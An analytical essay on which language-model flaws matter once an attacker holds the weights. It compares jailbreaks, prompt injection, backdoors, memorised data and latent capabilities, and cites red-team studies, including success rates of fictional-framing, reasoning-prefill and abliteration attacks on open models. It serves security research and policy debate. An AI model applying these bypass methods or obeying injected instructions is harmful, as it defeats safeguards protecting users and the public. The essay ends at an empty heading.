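# Which vulnerabilities still matter when an attacker holds a model's weights

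## What a person who holds the weights can do

A large language model is a program that produces text, and its behaviour depends almost entirely on a long list of learned numbers, its weights. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and others offer open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models on their own servers and sell access to these hosted models.

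Security researchers often use the same methods to look for flaws in open-weight and hosted models, but a flaw that is serious in a hosted model can be nearly irrelevant in an open one, because a person with the weights can do things that a customer can't. For example, a trick that gets a hosted chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent matters because the customer has no other way around the safeguard, while someone who has downloaded the model may simply remove it. Other flaws matter just as much once the model has been downloaded, and a few matter more.

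### Weights, fine-tuning and refusals

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a model as layers of small processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a weight. In pre-training, the first stage of training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about language, programming, chemistry and the other subjects in the examples. Nobody can read that knowledge directly from the weights, because no single weight stands for a fact or a rule.

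Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. It adjusts the pre-trained weights somewhat and takes a tiny fraction of the original effort. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images, for instance. In refusal training, a kind of fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with suitable refusals, or rewards it for declining and penalises it for complying. This changes when the model uses what it learned about toxic chemistry, but doesn't delete that knowledge. Because refusals are stored in the same weights as everything else the model learned, more fine-tuning can remove them, often with little effort.

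Developers of products like ChatGPT surround the model with other software, including filters that inspect requests and answers. These filters are separate programs that run on the developer's machines, so someone who runs the weights at home decides whether to use a filter.

### Four levels of access

Bengio and colleagues describe a spectrum of seven steps, from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights, training data and code are all public. Three of these steps matter most for security, as does theft of the weights, which no developer chooses.

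| Access | What the user can see | What the user can change | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted chat service | The answers | The wording of requests and a few settings | Watch use, filter it, patch the service, withdraw the model |
| Hosted fine-tuning service | The answers of a customised model | The model's behaviour, through training examples that the developer accepts | Screen the examples, test the result, and watch, filter, patch or withdraw as above |
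| Downloaded weights | The weights and every step of the computation | Anything | Offer a corrected version; ask websites to take copies down |
| Stolen weights of a hosted model | The weights and every step of the computation | Anything | Nothing to the thief's copy; everything to its own service |

OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a page of guidance for software developers, gives concrete examples of the powers in the top row. When its monitoring picks up possible abuse, OpenAI can hold back a response while it runs further checks, and if the check fails, the request stops before any text appears. In clearer cases OpenAI can block the individual user, and a whole organisation can lose access after repeated violations. A blocked user could get around the block by opening a new account. Many people reach a hosted model through a deployer, meaning a person or firm that runs the model inside a product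 used by others, so OpenAI has to ask deployers to prevent this.

A host can also withdraw a model and later restore it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), OpenAI dropped GPT-4o in August 2025 and restored it for paying subscribers after they objected. It then set a second removal from ChatGPT for 13 February 2026, while software developers kept their access for the time being.

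Patching is the least straightforward of the host's powers. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) compares models with ordinary software, where most security fixes change a few lines of code. A model has no such lines to change. Developers can try to fine-tune a fault away, but this is unreliable and sometimes only makes the fault harder to detect, and retraining from scratch costs too much to repeat for every discovery. A host's quick remedies therefore tend to be changes around the model, such as a new filter or a blocked account, which have the great advantage of reaching every customer at once.

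Hosted fine-tuning falls between renting a model and owning one. The customer uploads examples, the host trains a customised version on its own machines, and the customer uses that version without receiving its weights. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) argued in a January 2024 policy brief that such services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. As evidence, it cited a finding that fine-tuning on ten examples, for under twenty cents, was enough to compromise the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

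That model is old now, and OpenAI has since shown signs of checking at several points. On its user forum, *Fine-tuning blocked* quotes an error message in which the company's moderation system rejects a training file for containing too many examples that break its policies. *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* describes a finished model that failed OpenAI's safety tests. OpenAI also runs safety checks on fine-tuned models in use. The screening seems imprecise. One customer insisted that the rejected file was harmless and had gone through without trouble on GPT-3.5, and the other had passed the same tests earlier with the same data. Two complaints about false alarms don't show how much harmful training data gets through.

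When a customer fine-tunes a hosted model, the host still controls the result. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) gives 23 October 2026 as the shutoff date for seventeen OpenAI models and the versions customers had fine-tuned from them, though it is a blog article and so a weaker source than OpenAI itself. If those customers had held the weights, they could have kept running their models after that date.

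Someone who holds a model's weights can run the model offline, record every intermediate value as it computes an answer, fine-tune it on any material, or edit the weights directly. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, sorts weight holders by skill and resources. Ordinary users run a model unmodified and rely on published tricks. Skilled developers have a single machine and public tools for altering models. Professional teams can do full fine-tuning, and a few well-resourced actors have computing power and expertise comparable to an AI developer's.

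One professional team can remove a model's refusals and publish the modified model, which an ordinary user then only needs to download. But serving and fine-tuning the very largest models takes substantial computing power, as Tse and colleagues also note, so the danger from those models comes mostly from actors who have plenty of it. Small and medium-sized models don't have this protection.

Nobody can recall a released copy. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual seekers. But copies already on private machines keep working without any contact with the developer, and their owners can share them. A corrected version reaches only the people who choose to install it.

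The developer's real control over an open-weight model comes before release. Tse and colleagues give Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as an example. Vetted security partners first examined the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access through a hosted service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. It could have reversed any step before publishing the weights.

### Stolen weights

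Someone who steals a model's weights can do everything they could with openly released weights, usually with a better model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, says the thief can replicate the model's capabilities without doing the underlying research, strip its safeguards, and redistribute an unconstrained version at scale. Bengio and colleagues add that a thief is free of the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that push the leading companies towards caution.

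They knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, since a careful thief has no reason to disclose the theft. They also report research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, and that some of the necessary protections, such as secure hardware supply chains, would take years to build.

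An attacker can do the same things with a stolen copy of the weights as with an openly released one. After an open release, though, honest users also hold their own copies, and each of them has to hear about a fix and install it. After a theft, honest users still rely on the hosted service, so the developer can protect them all by adding a filter, blocking an attack or replacing the model, without their having to do anything.

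The thief may still be able to hurt those customers. With a private copy, he can search for inputs that defeat the model for as long as he likes, unseen by the developer, and then try them on the live service. Bengio and colleagues raise a similar worry about open-weight models, which attackers may use to find weaknesses in similar closed models. A stolen copy is identical to the live model until the developer changes the live one. So the developer has good reason to keep fixing flaws in the live model after its weights leak, even though the fixes won't reach the stolen copy.

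Distillation transfers a model's abilities to another model without copying its weights, though news reports can make it sound like weight theft. The copier sends a hosted model many questions and trains another model to imitate its answers. In September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, warned that six China-based AI firms had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Because all the questions pass through the host's service, the host has at least a chance of noticing and cutting them off.

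### Five classes of flaw

The word "vulnerability" covers several kinds of problem in a language model, which differ in who attacks and who gets hurt. Those two differences matter more than how clever the attack is.

A refusal bypass, usually called a jailbreak, is an input that gets an unaltered model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. The attacker is the model's user, and the victims are mostly people who never used the model. For example, a user might find a phrasing that extracts instructions for building a weapon, then use the weapon on strangers.

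In prompt injection, an outsider targets the user by hiding instructions in material that the model will read while working for that user, such as a web page, an email or a shared document. Zingg and colleagues give the example of a vendor who hides text on a product page so that automated shopping assistants buy a more expensive item, which the user pays for. In other cases the deployer bears the loss, since its product has acted for the outsider.

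A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular cue, the trigger, is present. For example, a coding assistant might write sound programs until a certain company's name appears in a file, and then leave a security hole. The attacker has to insert the backdoor before the victim gets the model. Zingg and colleagues list several possible attackers, including outsiders who plant text on websites from which developers gather training data, employees who tamper with the training, malicious developers, and impostors who upload an altered copy under a trusted name. The victims are deployers and their users.

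Memorised data is training text that a model can reproduce word for word or nearly so. Anyone who can query the model can try to extract this text, and someone who holds the weights can keep trying without a host watching. The people harmed are those whose data was in the training set, and they may never have used a language model. For example, if the developer's software collected an obscure page containing a woman's home address years ago, a stranger could now get the address by asking the model.

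A latent capability is an ability that a model has, or can easily gain, but that its released version does not show. It is a flaw only in a loose sense, since nothing malfunctions. An attacker who holds the weights can bring the ability out, usually by fine-tuning, and the public bears the risk. For example, a model that gives only vague answers about dangerous microbes when released might become a competent adviser on growing them after further training on specialist material. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it, but accept that developers can assess a hosted model as it runs, with its monitoring in place.

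Who installs a fix also depends on whom the flaw harms. Zingg and colleagues observe that a flaw in ordinary software usually threatens the people running it, which gives them a reason to update. A deployer who has built a product on an open-weight model has the same reason to fix prompt injection and backdoors, and will probably want the corrected version if one exists. A person who uses a refusal bypass to learn how to make a weapon has no such reason, because he is the attacker and the flawed copy suits him better. He can also keep that copy. People whose addresses a model has memorised are worse off than either, because they have no copy to update.

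## The case that refusal bypasses stop mattering

A person who wants dangerous answers from an open-weight model can ignore the developer's corrected version, or take it and remove its refusals, so the fix may make no difference to him. The case for discounting refusal bypasses in open-weight models generalises this point in four steps:

1. A weight holder can remove a model's refusals.
2. Removing them costs the weight holder no more than finding a good bypass.
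3. The altered model will do everything that the bypass would have got the original to do.
4. So the bypass gives the weight holder nothing new.

Suppose a model with downloadable weights refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous bacterium, but will explain it when the question is written as a scene from a play. An attacker could rewrite every question this way and hope it works each time, or he could download a version that someone else has retrained to stop refusing and ask his questions plainly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Training the original model to see through the play would therefore barely hinder the attacker.

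Software companies dismiss some bug reports on similar grounds. Microsoft's *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway* (2026) describes a report that an attacker could switch off two security features by changing certain settings, which only an administrator can change. *Reporting on what you could do*, an earlier post on the same blog, gives the general principle that an exploit requiring administrator rights isn't really an exploit, because the attacker ends up with the powers he started with. On this view, a weight holder is like the administrator. He already controls the whole model, so bypassing one of its rules doesn't give him any more control.

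### A test for all five classes

The argument implies a general test. A flaw in an open-weight model matters if it gives the weight holder something they could not get by altering the model, or if it harms someone who does not control the weights.

The second half needs a careful reading, because the victims of a home-made weapon don't control the weights either. Only harm caused by the flaw counts. One way to check is to ask whether anyone would be safer if the developer had fixed the flaw before release.

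An attacker who holds a model's weights would remove its refusals rather than bypass them, so fixing a refusal bypass protects nobody from that attacker. Fixing a weakness to prompt injection does protect people, because the attacker can't alter the victim's copy of the model. Removing a backdoor protects deployers and their users, who don't know it is there. Removing memorised personal data, such as a home address, makes the person it identifies safer, whoever holds the weights. Latent capabilities also matter, because an attacker could not bring out an ability that the model had never come close to learning.

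Memorised data and latent capabilities are in the weights themselves, so a report that reveals them can matter even when an attacker who holds the weights doesn't need the prompt it describes. A prompt that draws out a woman's address may add little for someone who can fine-tune the model until it recites its training data, but the presence of the address is still a flaw. Similarly, if a researcher uses a jailbreak to show that a model can plan a cyberattack, that ability could be very serious even if the jailbreak is useless to someone with the weights.

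### Narayanan and Kapoor's version

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have argued along these lines for several years, and their argument isn't limited to open models. *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, which they wrote with Lazar, dates from when Google's assistant was still called Bard. They use "model alignment" to mean methods that change the model itself, such as refusal training, as opposed to filters and other outside defences.

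They consider several kinds of attacker. A government or another well-funded organisation can train its own model. A scammer or a terrorist group with a small budget can pay someone to fine-tune the refusals out of an open model, and perhaps out of a hosted one. Everyday users, such as a teenager who wants to bully a classmate, use finished products and rarely have the time or skill to install and alter a model. Narayanan and colleagues consider refusal training useful against these users, alongside other defences such as scanning for known attack strings, but call it "pointless" against anyone who can write code or has even a small budget.

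Even when an attacker doesn't hold a model's weights, altered open models make bypassing its refusals less valuable, at least for jobs that an open model can do. A scammer who can't trick a hosted chatbot into writing a fraudulent website can switch to an open model that someone has already altered, since he doesn't need the best model available. Narayanan and colleagues add that even a worldwide ban on new open models would come too late, because the existing ones are good enough for scams and disinformation.

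A bypass still helps an attacker with tasks that only the newest hosted models can do. How much this matters depends on how far open models lag behind. Casper and colleagues cite estimates of 6 to 12 months. In 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor put the gap at a few months at most in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. On either estimate, a bypass in a leading hosted model probably loses much of its value within about a year, though the lag may differ a lot between abilities.

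In March 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor made a different argument in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argued that attackers can often get what they need through innocent requests, which would be true even if nobody could break a model's refusals. A phishing email is usually an ordinary email with a malicious link or attachment, and the model that writes the email never sees the attachment. The model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Someone spreading disinformation can likewise ask for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading context himself. These attackers don't need a refusal bypass, whether the model is open or hosted.

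The essay allows for exceptions, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Narayanan and Kapoor want models to refuse to produce it because it is harmful whatever anyone does with it. But by the first step of the argument, anyone who holds an open-weight model's weights can remove that refusal like any other. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making such material.

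Cullen objected to the essay's title two months later, in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). He argued that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system around it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. This is a fair criticism of the title, but it applies less to the essay itself, which says that aligning models is useful but not enough.

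Narayanan and Kapoor have since become more pessimistic about refusals. The 2024 essay called jailbreaks "potentially fixable". Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that refusals are inherently brittle and that this probably can't be fixed, because a model often lacks the context that determines whether a request is harmful. They still think refusals make misuse somewhat harder for casual attackers. Against serious ones, they recommend defences at the point of attack, such as email scanning and checks on orders for synthetic biology materials.

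None of this leads them to dismiss other flaws, and Narayanan and colleagues call prompt injection a serious risk.

### OpenAI's objection to refusal rates

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) draws a narrower conclusion, about how to test a model before releasing its weights. It studies gpt-oss, an open-weight model that OpenAI, where the research was done, was about to release. The paper criticises developers who estimate the possible harm from an open-weight model by how often it refuses unsafe requests, because this measures only the released version, while a determined attacker will fine-tune their own version.

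One of the biology tests asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released gpt-oss scored about zero because it always refused, but after malicious fine-tuning it beat the human experts' baseline. The near-zero score was therefore a misleading measure of what the model knew.

Wallace and colleagues also support the third step of the argument, that the altered model does everything a bypass would allow. They rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests until its refusal rate fell close to 0%, and its scores held up on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. To estimate the most that an attacker could get out of the hosted model o3 through jailbreaks, they used a version of o3 without refusals. They assumed that no bypass would get more out of a model than removing its refusals entirely, which is sensible, but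 they didn't test it. On their cybersecurity tests, the released gpt-oss never refused, so an attacker would have had no refusals to bypass.

OpenAI warns in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that attackers could fine-tune the models past their refusals, but it still trained the models to resist jailbreaks and tested whether they did. It also told companies that some of them would need extra safeguards to match the protections around its hosted models. The refusals are for people who use the models as released, including those companies' customers.

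The same distinction applies to a US government evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* says that the models' security shortcomings may endanger application developers, consumers and national security. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, the testers ran the weights on their own machines and tried publicly known jailbreak prompts. The results are useful to a company building a customer service bot on DeepSeek's weights, because its customers may try those prompts. They are much less useful for judging what a hostile weight holder could do, since an attacker could strip the refusals from DeepSeek's models and also from gpt-oss, one of the American models in the comparison.

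A hosted model's refusal rate is more informative, as long as its weights stay secret. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an article from the research group FAR.AI, tentatively judged OpenAI's o1 safe to offer as a hosted service, but added that OpenAI must keep its weights secure. The model had a lot of dangerous knowledge but complied with fewer than 15% of dangerous requests. The article asks companies to report safety tests from both before and after they add safeguards. Readers could then estimate the danger from both a hosted model and a stolen copy.

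### The strong claim and the weak claim

The strong version of the conclusion is that a refusal bypass in an open-weight model isn't a vulnerability at all, just as Microsoft says an exploit requiring administrator rights isn't really an exploit. The weak version is that the bypass is a vulnerability but ranks well below flaws such as backdoors.

The strong claim is true only if the argument holds for everyone who might use the bypass, so it fails if there is even one kind of exception, such as a bank customer who tricks the bank's chatbot without access to its weights. The weak claim allows for such exceptions, because it requires only that most serious attackers have an easier route. Narayanan and Kapoor's writing and OpenAI's conduct fit the weak claim much better, since they all see some value in refusals when people use an unaltered model.

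Both claims rest on the first three steps, which are empirical and could be false for some future model. The first step currently looks very well supported. University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that researchers could get past the safeguards of all 21 leading open-weight models they tested by modifying the models. Casper and colleagues go further, saying that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. If they are right, a developer can at best make the safeguards harder to remove.

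New research is therefore most likely to overturn the second step, about cost. Casper and colleagues say that developers of tamper-resistant safeguards often report resistance to thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning, but that the best safeguards have lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers attacked them. They add that even an attack of several thousand steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. But if a developer built refusals that took a million dollars to remove, a trick that anyone could type would be far cheaper than altering the model, and refusal bypasses would matter again. A developer who achieved better tamper resistance would therefore have to take jailbreak reports more seriously than its competitors do.

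If filtering dangerous material out of the training data kept the model from learning how to grow the bacterium, neither a bypass nor fine-tuning away the refusals would bring out the instructions. The bypass would still add nothing, and an attacker would have to supply the missing knowledge himself.

The third step is probably true for skilled attackers, but the best evidence for it comes from OpenAI staff who used the company's internal training tools. Amateurs may do more damage to a model when they remove its refusals. If their altered copies were noticeably worse at difficult tasks, a bypass would have an advantage for them because it leaves the weights unchanged.

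## The case that refusal bypasses still matter

The example of a bank customer who tricks a chatbot is enough to refute the strong claim. People who take refusal bypasses seriously also argue that such customers are common, that many would-be misusers can't alter a very large model, and that a bypass is useful evidence even when no attacker needs it.

### Open models inside other people's products

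A company's support chatbot may run on Llama or Qwen without its customers knowing. A customer could download the same model and strip out its refusals, but that wouldn't change how the company's copy behaves.

How much a bypass helps a customer depends on what he wants. If he wants instructions for making a bomb, an altered copy of the model works just as well, and tricking the company's chatbot mostly embarrasses the company. If he wants to delete other customers' records, he has to trick the company's chatbot, because only the company's copy can reach them.

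Many open models can now take actions of this kind. The security companies SentinelOne and Censys surveyed machines running Ollama, a free program for using open models on one's own computer, and found that more than 48% offered tool calling, which lets a model run code or operate other software. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 175,000 Publicly Exposed Ollama AI Servers Across 130 Countries* (2026) reports that the most severe risk the researchers saw was tool calling on a machine open to the internet without proper login checks.

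Some model developers leave much of the protection to deployers. Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) note in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, a Cisco study, that Meta expects developers to tailor safety to their own products, and that Mistral describes its Large-2 model as having no moderation mechanisms. A firm that installs such a model without adding safeguards has only the refusals in the weights to rely on. Microsoft assesses the risks of people running a model themselves, connecting it to tools and exposing it to the internet before releasing it, its AI red team lead, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, told Reuters (Newsmax, *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn*, 2026).

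The other side replies that deployers shouldn't rely on refusals at all. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the computer scientist Cappos calls the safeguards on open models "effectively meaningless". A bank would do better to prevent its chatbot from deleting records. Stricter refusals can also block legitimate work. CBS News reports that Hugging Face turned to open models when closed ones refused to help it with defensive security work.

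This is good advice, but many people who run open models ignore simpler advice. Ollama accepts connections only from its own machine unless the owner changes a setting, and it requires no password. SentinelOne and Censys still found about 175,000 Ollama machines open to the internet. IT-Administrator's *175.000 Ollama-Instanzen frei zugänglich* reports that nearly half ran the same model families in the same compressed format. A bypass that worked on one would therefore probably work on many others.

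Even so, these machines are a weak example of why refusals matter. Cornelißen (2026), in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, explains that a stranger who can reach an open Ollama server can also load another model onto it. In November 2026 the security firm Rapid7 found signs of outside access on 4,209 of 7,675 such servers. An outsider who can install an altered model doesn't need to get around the refusals of the one already there. The argument is strongest for deployers who have locked the server but rely on refusals alone to control what their customers can do with the tools.

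### Cisco's test of eight open models

Chang and colleagues measured how well refusals hold up in eight open-weight models as released. In the single-turn tests, they sent each model 1,024 prompts, drawn at random from a private collection, with no follow-up. In the multi-turn tests, the attacker conversed with the model, usually for five to ten exchanges, and adapted to each reply. OpenAI's old GPT-3.5 Turbo acted as the attacker, pursuing 96 harmful goals with five strategies, and also judged whether each attack had succeeded.

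| Model | Single-turn attacks that succeeded | Multi-turn attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Meta Llama 3.3 70B | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Alibaba Qwen3-32B | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Microsoft Phi-4 | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| Z.ai GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| OpenAI gpt-oss-20b | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| Google Gemma 3 1B | 15.3% | 25.9% |

The average success rate rose from 13% to 64%. Chang and colleagues describe the increase as twofold to tenfold, though their figures range from 1.7 times for Gemma to 8.5 times for Phi-4. They attribute Gemma's low multi-turn rate to Google's emphasis on safety. Gemma is also by far the smallest model whose size appears in its name, and it may have been less able to produce what the attacker wanted.

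The number of conversations is unclear. Chang and colleagues give a total of 499 "across all models", or about 62 per model. But 96 goals and five strategies make 480 combinations, so 499 may be the number for each model. If 499 is the total, the multi-turn rates are based on a small sample.

Cisco also has a commercial interest in the result. It ran the test with AI Validation, part of a security product it sells, and its advice to deployers includes adopting advanced AI security solutions. That doesn't make the figures wrong, and other researchers have found the same weakness. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) tested multi-turn attacks on ten very large models. For 79 of 100 harmful behaviours, the attacks succeeded against at least eight of the models. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) examined a version of Llama 3 hardened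 against attacks. Earlier work had cut the success rate of single-turn attacks on such models to about 4%, but multi-turn attacks worked almost as well on the hardened version as on ordinary Llama.

The size of the gap Cisco found between single-turn and multi-turn attacks is less certain. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) tested the same attacks in both formats, and single prompts succeeded 21.0% of the time and conversations 24.1%. Cisco used different prompts in its two tests, and only the multi-turn attacker could adapt. Much of the gap probably comes from adapting and trying again rather than from the length of the conversation.

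Hosted models also have this weakness. In a follow-up, Cisco tested 15 of them from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI and reported multi-turn attack success rates between 7.9% and 88.3%, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

All these rates measure how models behave, which is weak evidence of harm. Cisco counted an attack as a success if the model produced harmful or inappropriate content, revealed private instructions or got around a built-in restriction. A biased paragraph could therefore count as much as a piece of malware, and Cisco doesn't describe checking whether the malware ran. The automatic judge may also have been wrong. The researchers who studied the hardened Llama found that their automatic judges didn't always apply their definition of success, so they checked five attacks by hand. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (2025) warns more generally against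 using attack success rates uncritically.

Chang and colleagues also tested models rather than finished products, which may have filters. Their results are most useful to a deployer choosing a model, because they show how little refusals alone protect against a persistent customer. But the results also weaken the case for treating each new bypass as serious. If an old model playing the attacker succeeds in more than half of its conversations, publishing or blocking one more prompt makes little difference.

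### Skill, hardware and a published prompt

The friction argument concerns people who could download the weights but would struggle to alter them. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is a good test because it is very large and very capable. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, and report that the same attacks failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models.

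ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* reports that a prompt presenting the task as a fictional security exercise worked 64% of the time, and that supplying part of the model's reasoning in advance worked 92% of the time. The success rate was 100% on a copy that Anthropic had altered by abliteration, an edit to the weights that removes most refusals without retraining. The edit took about 2,200 hours of computing on specialised chips and cost about $4,400.

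Copying a prompt from a website is free and takes no technical skill, and on these figures it works about two times in three. Removing the model's refusals would take thousands of dollars and some expertise. Most people who might misuse a model are more like the teenage bully that Narayanan and colleagues describe than a professional team.

Only one person has to weaken a model's refusals for others to use the altered version. famesystems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026) describes Abliteration AI, which weakened GLM-5.3's refusals, runs the altered model on its own machines and sells access. Its customers don't need their own chips or technical skill, but they do have to pay and deal with a company that could keep records, which may deter some of them.

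The hardware half of the friction argument is weaker than it looks. Someone who can't run an altered GLM-5.3 can't run the original either, since abliteration doesn't make a model larger. He has to use somebody else's copy, so he can either trick a host's ordinary GLM-5.3 or pay for one that doesn't refuse. Z.ai says it trains the model to refuse, screens risky requests and monitors the model's work, according to the Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen. If a host uses all of these protections, a published prompt has to get past the screening and monitoring as well as the refusals.

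Criminals can also buy help from each other. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* describes a growing underground economy of brokers, payment services and marketplaces for cyber weapons. The Hacker News reports that one group scanned the internet for unprotected AI servers, checked how well they answered and resold access to them at a discount. A refusal bypass may be easier for these buyers than other methods, because they can only send questions to whatever model the victim installed, and that model may still refuse.

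That leaves people who would try a prompt they happened to see but wouldn't look for an altered model or pay for one. Friction matters if there are many of them and some could do serious harm.

### What a bypass reveals about a model

A working bypass also lets people test what a model knows with little effort. With a good one, an outsider might have discovered, without any fine-tuning, how misleading gpt-oss's near-zero biology score was.

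In Anthropic's work on GLM-5.3, the altered model did about as well as the original on science tests and lost only a few per cent on some of the cybersecurity tests. A researcher who gets past the original's refusals with a prompt therefore probably sees much the same abilities, without paying $4,400 to alter the model. This matters most to university groups and independent testers without many chips.

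Those who discount bypasses can accept nearly all of this, since they already count a dangerous ability as serious however a researcher exposed it. They can add that if a bypass draws out correct instructions for making a toxin, the model contains that knowledge, but a failed bypass doesn't show that the knowledge is absent. An attacker with the weights could find out by fine-tuning.

### If altering a model became expensive

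Attempts to make models tamper-resistant have achieved little so far. A bypass could become the cheapest way past a model's refusals only if altering the model cost too much for everyone willing to share the result. Most teenagers can't afford $4,400, but that price didn't stop Anthropic from altering GLM-5.3, and Abliteration AI made its own version to sell. The average misuser's budget therefore matters less than the budgets of people who would remove the refusals and give away or sell the altered model.

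Time matters as well as money. On 14 August 2026 Z.ai said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). By 8 September Abliteration AI was selling access to its altered version. If Z.ai kept to its schedule, a bypass was the only easy way past the published model's refusals for at most eleven days.

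Z.ai evidently thought the safeguards were worth a delay, and US government evaluators pay attention to them too. CAISI, the AI testing centre at the standards agency NIST, rated the safeguards and security of GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, as "mixed" in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Neither example proves that the refusals stop serious attackers, but a developer who measured how hard they are to remove from each new model would at least know when a bypass had become important again.

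### Who uses altered models

No public survey seems to show how many people use altered open models and how many use the originals. Cisco counted around 400 million downloads of leading open models from Hugging Face by August 2025, but one person or automated system can download the same model many times. Casper and colleagues report thousands of models with disabled safeguards, though some of them may have hardly any users.

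The closest figure comes from the Ollama survey, in which SentinelOne and Censys found 201 machines with "uncensored" prompt templates, roughly one in 870 of those they saw. A prompt template is fixed text that the software places around every request, so changing it doesn't alter the weights. If these owners relied on the template alone, they chose something close to a bypass even though they held the weights and, under the argument for discounting bypasses, didn't need one. But some may have been running altered models as well. The count also misses anyone who downloaded an altered model and kept the ordinary template, and it leaves out machines kept off the public internet, which a careful criminal would probably use.

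The researchers could also read the system prompts, the standing instructions that a deployer gives a model, for about a quarter of the models they observed. They judged that 7.5% of these prompts could enable harmful activity. Across the survey, they saw models used for hacking, harassment, scams, theft of personal data and, in some cases, child sexual abuse material. These findings are evidence that people misuse open models, but they don't show how often the models refused these people or what they did after a refusal.

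Casper and colleagues report the clearest case of misuse with altered models, in which people use modified image generators to make child sexual abuse material. So at least some people with a strong motive alter models or find someone who has. This supports those who doubt that bypasses matter, but image generators are usually much smaller than GLM-5.3, and their users' behaviour may be a poor guide to what people who want help with a cyberattack would do.

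When the police or a hosting company investigate misuse of an open model, they could record whether the person used an altered copy, a bypass or a request that the model never refused. A few hundred such records would show which route offenders take. They would still not include the people who gave up after a refusal, who are the people the friction argument is about.

An experiment could test whether published bypasses help people who would not otherwise get past a model's refusals. Researchers could ask people with no training in machine learning to get a harmless piece of information from a large open model trained to refuse that request. One group would receive a published bypass prompt, while another would have only a search engine and a small budget. If most of the second group soon found an altered model, or a service that sells access to one, then finding a way around refusals would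 be too easy for published bypasses to matter much. If most of them gave up while the first group succeeded, the prompt would have given people access they otherwise lacked, and the researchers could then test whether a corrected model stopped the first group too.

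## How cheaply refusals can be removed from current open models

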